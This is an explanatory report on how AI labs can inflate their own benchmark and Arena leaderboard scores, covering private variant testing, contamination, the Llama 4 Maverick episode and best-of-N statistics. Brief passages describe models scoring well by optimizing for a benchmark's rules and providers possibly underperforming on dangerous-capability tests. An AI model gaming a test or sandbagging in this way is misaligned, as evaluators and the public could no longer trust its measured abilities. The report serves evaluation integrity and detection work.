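# Detecting manipulation of AI evaluations by the labs being evaluated: methods and lessons from sports integrity

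## How can a lab influence its own score?

An AI evaluation is a test that gives an AI model a score for some ability, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves or how often people prefer its answers to a rival's. The provider is the lab or company behind the model, and the evaluator is the organisation that runs the test and publishes the scores. Unlike a student taking a school exam, a provider can often decide which version of its model is tested, when, how many times, and which results become public. Sports bodies and bookmakers have long run systems for detecting match-fixing, a related problem. Some of their methods may also work for AI evaluations, but others probably won't because the motives differ.

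The scores matter because people with money and authority act on them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that managers use them to choose which model to deploy, regulators to judge whether a system is ready, and journalists to report on AI progress. The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which Branford and Kraft interpret as a duty to benchmark that determines access to the market. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. That leaderboard is now a large business, and the labs are among its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations, and in October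 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a valuation of $3.1 billion in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Providers also use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a wrong score on those tests can do more harm than one that leads to a bad purchase.

### Fixed questions and public votes

A benchmark combines a set of data with a metric for scoring the answers. In a static benchmark, both stay fixed. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, gives every model the same 2,500 questions from many academic subjects. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say such tests are popular because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. But because the questions don't change, they or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data once they are public. This is called contamination, and the score then partly measures memory.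 Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. Large models train on trillions of words, many of them from the web, and Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, regard some leakage at that scale as increasingly inevitable.

Vote-based leaderboards have no fixed questions. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, and two models picked by the platform answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427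 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### The Arena score

A plain win rate would mislead, since a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and predicts each contest from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength β_A and B has strength β_B, then

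$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_B - \beta_A}}$$

A computer searches for the set of model strengths that makes the wins and losses recorded in the votes most probable. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method infers how A would do against C, even if A and C have never met.

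The last step stretches the strengths onto the scale that chess players know as Elo, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here R is the Arena score. On the November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. With a gap of 7 points, the first-place model should win about 51 of every 100 decisive votes against the runner-up. With a gap of 100 points, it would win about 64. A very small difference in what users prefer can therefore decide who may advertise a first place.

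The method assumes that each model stays the same throughout. LMSYS warned that models running on a company's own servers can change without notice. For example, Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. After LMSYS separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, although LMSYS could not rule out that the voters had changed in the meantime.

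Every score also carries sampling noise because it rests on a limited number of votes. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that noise could be. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times with no ties, and A wins 510. The best estimate is that A leads by 7 points, but the interval runs from about 15 points behind to 29 points ahead. With 10,000 votes and the same win rate, it runs from roughly 0 to 14 points ahead. Halving the width takes about four times as many votes. Arena converts the intervals into a "rank spread" shown beside each model. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

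The noise is large enough to change a model's rank. In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted the same model to Arena twice under different labels, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with an interval of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

An interval covers only this kind of noise, not bias in who votes or how they vote. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the extra votes tighten the intervals, but also that these voters favoured the model on the left, which Arena then had to correct for. The interval also doesn't account for selection. If a provider picked a version because its score came out high, the whole interval is too high as well.

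### Tries, dates and tailoring

**Private testing** means scoring unreleased versions of a model, called variants, on an evaluation without publishing the results. If a provider has five equally good variants, each with a true Arena score of 1,400, noise might give them measured scores of 1,388, 1,396, 1,401, 1,407 and 1,415. The provider releases the last one, and the leaderboard shows 1,415. Nobody has falsified a vote, but the extra 15 points are luck and would tend to disappear in votes cast after the provider made its choice. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants, here five. Real variants usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Singh and colleagues point out that providers normally finish development with several good candidates and have to pick one somehow. That makes the practice harder to condemn and harder to measure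 from outside.

A lab can use **timing** to improve its standing without changing the model. A provider that hears a rival will launch something stronger on Thursday might move its own launch to Tuesday, lead the table for two days and advertise its first place for months. A less obvious method is optional stopping, which means ending data collection because the current result looks good. A provider might watch its score move between 1,390 and 1,410 as votes come in, and ask for publication at the top of the range. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* prevent this for public models, since no one can pause or end a test once it has begun, but a provider can still withdraw an unreleased model.

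Quick changes at the top of the leaderboard are hard to interpret. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that no one develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That inference seems fair, but the sequence is much weaker evidence that either company chose its release date with the other in mind.

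**Shaping** means building or presenting a model for the test. A provider could commission 10,000 practice problems in the style of a coding benchmark, which would raise the model's score sharply but hardly improve its work on customers' code. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion of this sort about SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark. A provider could also submit a special version tuned to please voters with long, friendly answers, while the served model, the one the public can use, is plainer and cheaper to run. The 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 concerned such a version. Or a provider could run twelve benchmarks and announce accurate scores for only the seven in which it leads.

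A lab can shape its score without intending to. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so a model can end up tailored to a test even if nobody at the company chose that. IT之家 reported that during 2026 the labs themselves found their models earning high marks by optimizing for a benchmark's rules, without having the ability to match.

### What the rules forbid

Whether any of this is cheating depends on the evaluator's rules, and the status of a practice can change within a year or so. Singh and colleagues described the private testing they found in early 2025 as an unstated policy that only some providers knew about. (Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as they disclose.) Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, explicitly allows all providers to test multiple variants. It classifies providers' conduct roughly as follows.

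| What the provider does | Position under Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Tests several unreleased variants | Allowed, within the system's capacity |
| Withdraws an unreleased variant | Allowed |
| Keeps the number of variants and their scores to itself | Allowed; the policy does not ask for disclosure |
| Tries to stop the test of a public model | Ruled out; the test continues and the score appears |
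| Launches a different model from the one Arena listed early | Breach; Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again |
| Ends access within 30 days of launch | Breach; Arena removes the model |

Providers that want a listing before launch must confirm in writing that the tested model and the public one are identical, which gives investigators a specific claim to check. Arena also marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This partly corrects for luck in best-of-N selection without accusing anyone.

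Most of the argument is about the middle of the table. Arena says in its *FAQ* that companies try many variations internally anyway, and that testing them in public gives ordinary users a say. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. They object mainly to labs being free to hide the losing scores, and they want every result published and a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time.

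Static benchmarks tend to have fewer rules, or none. According to Wohnig and colleagues, teams can train on test questions, submit as often as they like and report selectively, "often within current norms", and no oversight body exists to stop them. Even a serious benchmark may rely on informal agreements. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and then used its o3 model's score on them to advertise the model. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept the funding quiet until the launch, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The secrecy is a reason to trust the score less, though it does not show that OpenAI broke the promise.

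A statistical check can show that a set of scores would be very unlikely if the provider had submitted one variant and published the result. But the provider can be penalised only if a written rule defines what it did as a breach. If the rules permit thirty variants, an evaluator who proves that a provider tested thirty can at most correct the score or attach a warning.

### Closer to doping than to match-fixing

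A provider usually wants its model to look better than it is, so it resembles an athlete who dopes more than a match-fixer. Match-fixers usually lose on purpose, because losing is easier to arrange than winning (a bribed goalkeeper can let a shot in, but a bribed striker may still fail to score), and they profit by betting on the other side.

Investigators can't look for all the same signs in an inflated AI score as in a fixed match. A team that fixes a match may play below its known level, and the fix may also leave a trace in the betting market. A lab can benefit from an inflated score without any bets, and the score is hard to tell from honest improvement, which arrives every few months in this field. Anti-doping officials have the same difficulty with an athlete's breakthrough season, so they test blood and urine instead of relying on race times. The nearest equivalents for an AI model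 would be its training data, the log of its submissions and the served model itself.

Doping is a better comparison for shaping than for best-of-N selection, which doesn't improve performance when the variants are equally good. A sprinter's personal best is also the top result of many attempts, but people accept it because they understand the term and can look up the other races. When a leaderboard lists the best of one lab's five private scores beside a rival's only score, readers aren't told that the first score was selected and can't look up the other four.

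Tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, reverse the usual incentive to score high. A low score may spare the provider expensive safeguards or a delayed launch, so, like a match-fixer, it could have a reason to underperform deliberately.

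## What is known about private testing of many variants?

Outsiders can't look up private tests, because Arena removes the votes on unreleased models from the data it publishes. Most of what they know comes from the audit by Singh and colleagues, which began with a complaint from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere Labs had put a model called Aya Expanse on Arena in October 2024, and its researchers noticed that Arena showed it to voters far less often than the big companies' models. They asked the organisers about this in November and learned during the discussion that some providers were testing several variants at once. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it had a commercial as well as a scientific reason to pursue the matter.

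The audit's evidence on private testing is narrower than its full dataset, which covers 243 models from 42 providers and about 2 million battles (Arena's term for contests between two anonymous answers). Nearly all of those battles come from records of released models, which contain nothing about hidden ones. The researchers based their count of private variants on battles they collected themselves between January and March 2025, about 5,900 on the main leaderboard and some 500 on the one for questions about images.

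### Asking the models who made them

The researchers wrote a script that opened Arena in a web browser and started about 150 battles a day. It entered "Who are you?", or a longer version that also asked who had trained the model. It then entered a question easy enough that both models should give the same answer, such as the capital of England in one word, and voted for a tie. Arena doesn't count votes once a model's identity has been revealed in the conversation, so the sampling should not have affected any scores. When an unfamiliar label such as "kronus" repeatedly appeared after the votes, and the answers under that label were consistently "Llama, trained by Meta", the researchers counted the model as one of Meta's variants.

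This method is clever but rough, since models can be wrong about who made them. Arena was testing some experimental routers of its own at the time, and these gave their identity as ChatGPT or a Google model. Llama is a particular problem because anyone can download and modify it, and a modified copy may still name Meta as its maker. A few of the variants attributed to Meta could therefore belong to someone else, and two of the attributions to Meta on the main leaderboard are based on a single answer each. But Arena knows exactly who submitted each model, and its reply to the audit lists alleged errors without disputing Meta's count, which is fairly good evidence that the count is about right.

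| Provider | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Further ones on the vision leaderboard | Largest share of one day's battles for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 17.9% (private variant) |
| Google | 10 | none found | 34.2% (private variant) |
| Amazon | 7 | none found | 16.4% (private variant) |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 10.9% (private variant) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 34.0% (GPT-4.5, public) |
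| xAI | 1 | none found | 22.0% (private variant) |
| Reka | 1 | none found | 3.3% (private variant) |

The four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard were experiments by Singh and colleagues. They write that Meta tested all 27 of its variants in March alone, but their sampling table shows one of these, "frost", in battles on 17 February. They could not identify who made another 14 models, including "kiwi", "pineapple" and "dry_goods".

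### Why these are minimum figures

A sample of 150 battles a day can miss a variant that few voters see. If a variant took part in 1% of battles for a single day, the chance that none of the 150 sampled battles included it was about one in five. A variant that took part in 5% of battles for a week would almost certainly have appeared in the sample. The undercount for the main leaderboard in those three months is therefore probably small.

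The researchers left bigger gaps by sampling the vision leaderboard only from 9 to 28 March and not sampling Arena's specialised coding leaderboards. Their data also covers only one quarter of one year, the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 launch. A provider that launched its big model in the autumn would appear to test less, so the table is a poor guide to who tests most.

LMArena's April 2025 retrospective, *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, reported more than 300 pre-release evaluations since the site began and more than 400 models evaluated across all its leaderboards, so private testing was evidently routine by then. In its reply to the audit, Arena counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for "labs like xAI/OpenAI", which implies roughly three to five for each of those labs. The audit had found six for Cohere, three for OpenAI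 and one for xAI. Part of the difference may come from April, which Arena's figure includes and the audit's doesn't.

Nobody outside Arena and the providers knows how the hidden variants scored. Singh and colleagues could see that Meta was testing 27 models but could not see their scores, so they used simulations and their own test submissions to estimate how much a provider gains by picking the best variant. They and Arena disagree widely about the size of that gain.

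### Votes and prompts

A provider with many variants on the site also collects more data. Arena sends its visitors' prompts to each model through an API, an interface for requests from other software, so whoever runs the model receives every prompt sent to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Providers whose models a third party hosted could usually get only the public data or, on request, 20% of the data involving their own models.

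The last column of the table is also related to private testing. For every provider listed except OpenAI, the model that voters met most often on a single day was unreleased. Arena gives new models, including private variants, extra battles so that their scores settle quickly. The percentages are imprecise. OpenAI's 34% is 34 battles out of 100, which is compatible with anything from about 25% to 43%. Each figure is also the highest of many noisy daily values, so it is biased upward for the same reason as a best-of-N score, and the bias is larger for a provider with many models.

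Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data over the whole period and Google received 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% in total, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The estimates are based on the number of battles each provider's models were in.

Training on data from Arena can improve a model's results on Arena prompts. Some prompts recur, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were sent again word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4%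 and 65.9%).

Arena fairly objected that another AI model, rather than human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. ArenaHard results normally track the Arena ranking very closely, but they might not for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment shows that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena's kind of question. It can't show how many points this would be worth with real voters, or that any large lab did it.

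### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced a new family of models and released two of them, Scout and Maverick, for download. Its highlights for Maverick included "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The downloadable Maverick was a different version. Meta did disclose that the score came from an experimental version, but most readers would take the phrase as a description of the downloadable model.

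Users noticed within days that the two versions wrote differently. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people found the model on Arena drastically different from the Maverick that other companies were hosting, even with Meta's recommended settings. Researchers then found the explanation in the fine print of Meta's documentation, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

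Arena responded on about 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard. It also said Meta should have made clearer that the submission was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. The published battles supported what users had reported. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version had ranked second. A user's post of 11 April, reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, listed the public version in 32nd place.

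Despite its harsh headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's label. Meta told reporters, rather evasively, that it experimented with all sorts of versions. Arena's role got less attention. The rules that LMSYS (2024) had published the year before allowed the leaderboard to list only models that third parties could use, and it's hard to see how the experimental Maverick qualified unless Meta was serving it in one of its own apps.

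The fall from second place to 32nd doesn't show how much Meta gained by picking the luckiest of its 27 private variants. It measures the difference between two models: the experimental version, which was tuned to please voters and ranked second, and the one Meta released. Whether the experimental version scored highest of the 27 isn't public. People often tell the two episodes as one story, and the abstract of the audit's version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourages this. In it, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and write that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public in second place, but Meta had not released the second-place model.

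### Arena's reply to the audit

Arena disputed the charge that private testing had been an unstated policy, pointing out that its rules on unreleased models had been online since 1 March 2024. Willison (2024) quoted the relevant passage on 30 April of that year, which confirms that the rules were public by then. They allowed a provider to test "unreleased models" under anonymous labels, to receive the results privately and to withdraw a model before its score had settled. They did not mention testing several variants of the same model. A provider could interpret the plural "models" as permission to do so, but a small lab might well not think of submitting ten versions. Cohere's researchers apparently did not think of it until they asked, although their company had had models on the site since March 2024.

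Arena responded to concerns about fairness by saying that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, if there is capacity, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more. It cited Cohere's nine tests as an example. At least four of these were the auditors' own probes, which makes the example weak, but it does show that Arena accepted such requests from a smaller company. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and inferred that only some providers had heard of the option. Academic labs also train fewer large models, which could also explain the absence. Knowing how Arena divided its capacity when requests exceeded it would help settle the question. In its first response on X, reported by The Decoder, Arena wrote only that it tried to satisfy all requests within its capacity.

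The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena put their share of the leaderboard at 40.9% and said the audit had wrongly put it at 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the audit's separate figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena explained the uneven sampling by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That would explain part of the pattern, but it also gives more data to the providers that are already ahead.

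Arena also argued that private testing helps providers find the version people like best, and that a good benchmark should do this. That is a good reason to test variants when choosing a product, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about comparing a score selected from several variants with the score of a rival that tested only one.

### How the rules changed

In the same reply, Arena promised to state openly that every provider may test multiple variants and to publish a list of retired models. It also promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel.

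The first two were in place by the middle of 2025. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains a new sentence on multiple variants, with the qualifier "subject to our system's constraints", and a public list of models retired from 15 June. The list matters because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in battles any more, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. In the same policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, up from 20% the year before, which would let anyone recompute the ranking. For models that had never appeared on the leaderboard, it said only that it might release data, labelled "anonymous".

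In the 30 April 2026 version of its policy, Arena applies the "preliminary" label even if the provider tested only one variant, which is stricter than what was promised. The label is also vaguer, because the threshold is now "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000. Arena has dropped the promise to publish every vote behind the ranking, and the policy now refers to releasing "a fraction of the data".

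The written confirmation that the two models are identical addresses the Maverick affair most directly, but Arena asks for it only when its visitors get a model before the general public does. In that case, the provider must also announce publicly that general access will follow within two weeks of the score. If Arena had asked Meta for such a confirmation in April 2025, Meta would have had to release the experimental version or sign a false statement. The policy does not require this confirmation in the more common case, in which a provider tests a model anonymously and then launches it through its own API.

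A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now limits the leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and come from their original developers, but it does not change private testing.

### What is still hidden

More than a year after the audit, a reader of the leaderboard still can't find out how many variants a provider tested before a launch, what the other variants scored, or which votes were cast before the release. Arena has all of this information. It also gives providers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, but doesn't publish how much each provider receives. Under the April 2026 policy, at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one, but the actual share isn't public. The policy also contains nothing on whether labs that pay Arena for evaluations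 can test more variants than others.

Private testing continued after the audit. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared on Arena under the codename "summit" and a Google image model as "Nano Banana", according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Both tests became known because the companies later launched the models. Tests of losing variants would not be revealed this way, because those variants are not launched.

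There is less public evidence for 2026. Arena's changelog lists new models almost daily but no private tests. A few entries show scores changing after a launch. On 5 May 2026, Arena revised the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to reflect "Arena's full user base", which suggests that the first score came from a narrower group. On 12 July, it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast on or after 1 July, without giving a reason. The model had been on the leaderboard since 10 June, so the discarded votes may not have come from private tests. Since 30 July, Arena has also shown automatic ratings, called AutoEval, while human votes accumulate.

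Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 count, and a repeat might find fewer variants. One of Amazon's variants, "raspberry", already left its maker's name out of most of its answers, and a provider can instruct any model to do the same. The method does not work on static benchmarks with public questions, because a provider can run them privately as often as it likes and there are no anonymous battles for an outsider to sample.

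## How much does picking the best of many tries gain, and can outsiders tell?

The scores of Meta's 27 private variants are secret. Anyone can still estimate how much a provider's score gains from luck when it publishes the best of 27 results, because that gain depends mainly on the number of variants and the noise in each score.

### The best of N noisy scores

Suppose a provider submits N copies of one model under different labels. They all have the same true score μ, and their measured scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The highest score lies below some value x only if all N scores do. So if one score has a probability F(x) of lying below x, the highest has a probability of F(x) multiplied by itself N times. For a bell curve, the average highest score works out as

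$$E[\text{highest}] = \mu + a_N\,\sigma, \qquad a_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. The number a_N is the average lead of the best copy over the true score, in standard deviations. It is 0 for one copy, 0.56 for two and 2.00 for 27. Singh and colleagues prove that the lead is positive for any kind of noise, as long as there are at least two independent tries.

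On Arena, σ depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half of its n votes,

$$\sigma \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 Arena points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 13 points too high. That is nearly twice the gap between first and second place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

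Each additional copy adds less than the one before. Going from 27 copies to 50 raises the expected gain from luck by under 2 points. Singh and colleagues propose a cap of three variants, which would still allow an expected gain of about 5 points.

### Real differences between variants

Now suppose that the variants differ in quality, as real ones usually do, and that their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured scores vary more, because the noise comes on top:

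$$\sqrt{15^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 16.3$$

The best of 27 now beats the average variant by about 2.00 × 16.3, or 33 points. On average, true quality and luck contribute to this lead in proportion to their variances. True quality therefore accounts for 15²/16.3², or 85%, of the lead, which is about 28 points, and luck accounts for the other 5.

| Variants tried | Luck if all are identical | Real gain if true scores vary by 15 | Luck if true scores vary by 15 |
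|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 28 | 5 |
| 50 | 14 | 31 | 6 |

Only luck can separate identical variants, but a variant with a true advantage of 25 points will usually win with or without lucky votes. The gain from luck therefore shrinks from 13 points to 5 when the variants differ.

If the evaluator counts only votes cast after the provider's choice, the 28 points remain and the 5 points from luck disappear on average. If the evaluator pools old and new votes, the part from luck shrinks as new votes are added. Adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones halves it, and adding 27,000 leaves a tenth.

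Collecting new votes won't remove the 28 points, because Arena's voters really do prefer that variant. A rival that develops equally good models but submits only one, without knowing which voters would like best, still ends up about 28 points behind. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider with a weaker family of models tests several and overtakes a provider with a stronger family that submits only one. Statistics can't settle whether this is unfair or simply good product development, because that dispute is about values and access.

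### Eleven points or a hundred?

Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants rose. Their preprint reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the conference version.

The formula above implies that gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. The two results therefore depend on very different assumptions about how much the variants differ, and no lab has published data that would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

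Arena made much the same criticism in *Feedback on Figure 7*, an undated technical note. It objected that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve without using the Bradley-Terry model, and that the chosen variance determined the result. The preprint, however, describes simulated battles and Bradley-Terry scores. In its reply, Arena referred to an "original plot" and said it was working with the researchers on amendments, so the 100 points may be left over from an earlier version.

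Arena made its own estimate by simulating many identical submissions, starting from real data from the site. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, while the simple formula gives 14. Ties may explain the difference, since a tie adds less noise than a decisive vote. If a third of the votes were ties, the formula would give about 12.

Arena's 11 points are therefore a credible estimate of the gain from luck. Most of the disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues' larger figures also include real differences between variants, which Arena deliberately leaves out.

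Arena goes too far, though, in calling the luck "negligible", because eleven points is more than the November gap between first and second place. Arena also assumes at least 3,000 votes per model in its note, but according to its reply, it used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 16 points too high.

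### Two experiments on the real leaderboard

The only direct public test of this luck comes from Singh and colleagues, who in March 2025 submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images as well as text. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap of 17 points. Judging by their confidence intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so this gap is quite ordinary.

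Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlap and that the copies therefore behaved as expected. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider that keeps the 1069 score and withdraws the 1052 still gains 8 or 9 points over the average of the two. The intervals are about as wide as 1,000 votes would produce. If a provider picked the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies with that many votes each, that copy's score would be about 22 points too high.

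In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. One scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce a gap of at least 38 points only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the difference was probably real.

But this is only one pair, and the researchers describe the figures as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models". If that means they chose the moment when the gap was widest, the 38-point gap is itself a selected figure. The experiment makes it plausible that final candidates from the same lab can differ by tens of points on Arena, but it doesn't establish the typical spread.

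### Why a single score doesn't reveal the number of tries

An outsider sees one published score and the scores of rivals, and the same lead is compatible with any number of hidden tries. A 12-point lead could belong to a model that the provider tested once and that is truly 12 points better, to the luckiest of 27 models that are no better than the rival, or to a good model that was unlucky. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden tries a published lead could withstand before it stopped being good evidence that the provider had a better model.

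They start from the assumption that none of the provider's k variants is truly better than the rival. Among all the situations that fit this assumption, a big lead is most likely if every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate with that worst case. The lead is expressed in standard errors and called z. The probability that the best variant leads by more than z is

$$p = E_H\!\left[\,1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{\!k}\,\right], \qquad r = 1-\frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}$$

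H is the luck that all the variants share, and E_H averages over its possible values. Once H is fixed, each variant's remaining luck is independent of the others', so the k-th power is the chance that none of them leads by more than z. If p is below 5%, Yang and Chen accept the lead as evidence even after k tries.

ρ_w is the correlation between the noise in the scores of two variants from the same provider, and ρ_b is the correlation between the noise in a variant's score and the rival's. On a static benchmark, every model answers the same questions, so questions that happen to suit one variant will probably suit the provider's other variants too. When luck raises all the variants' scores together, the provider can't gain from it by choosing among them. If the variants were copies that always gave the same answers, 27 tries would all yield the same score.

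On Arena, different voters judge each variant, so the random errors in the variants' scores are almost independent. Yang and Chen checked this with 135,632 public battles and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same provider, which is compatible with zero. This makes Arena close to the worst case for best-of-N selection. On a static benchmark with a correlation of 0.56 between variants, the gain from luck would be about two thirds as large, relative to the noise in one score.

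The table shows how large a lead Yang and Chen would require after 27 tries, if the correlation with the rival is 0.5.

| Assumption | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| A single try | 1.65 | 1 |
| 27 tries, correlation 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 27 tries, correlation 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 27 tries, correlation 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 27 tries, correlation 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
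| 27 tries, no assumption about correlation | 2.90 | 27 |

### The sensitivity curve

An outsider knows neither k nor the correlation among the hidden variants, so Yang and Chen report a curve instead of a verdict. For each possible minimum correlation, the curve gives the largest number of tries the lead can withstand. This resembles the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's "file-drawer number", an estimate of how many unpublished failures would overturn a published finding.

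One of Yang and Chen's examples is the top model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of openly available models by their average score on six static benchmarks. It led the nearest model from another provider by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, they find that the lead withstands up to 8 hidden variants if every pair correlates at 0.56 or more, 11 at 0.71, and 30 at 0.86. A reader who believes the provider tried five versions can therefore accept the claim, but one who suspects 27 would have to assume a correlation of at least 0.85.

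The curve presents the uncertainty honestly, but it relies on a correlation that is hard to determine even when the variants are public. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the correlation was 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmarks gives them equal weight, and GSM8K contributes about 91% of the noise in the average because it has fewer questions. The variants agreed much less on mathematics, so the correlation of their average scores was only 0.46.

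When the researchers treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the figure rose to 0.92. The same five models can therefore look nearly interchangeable or quite different, depending on what the analyst treats as random. The correlation also varied with the training method. Among variants of the larger Qwen model, those made with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had a typical correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for those trained on example answers.

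### Most neighbours were never distinguishable

Yang and Chen applied their method to 394 claims on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, each comparing a model with a neighbour from another provider. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the provider had tried only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

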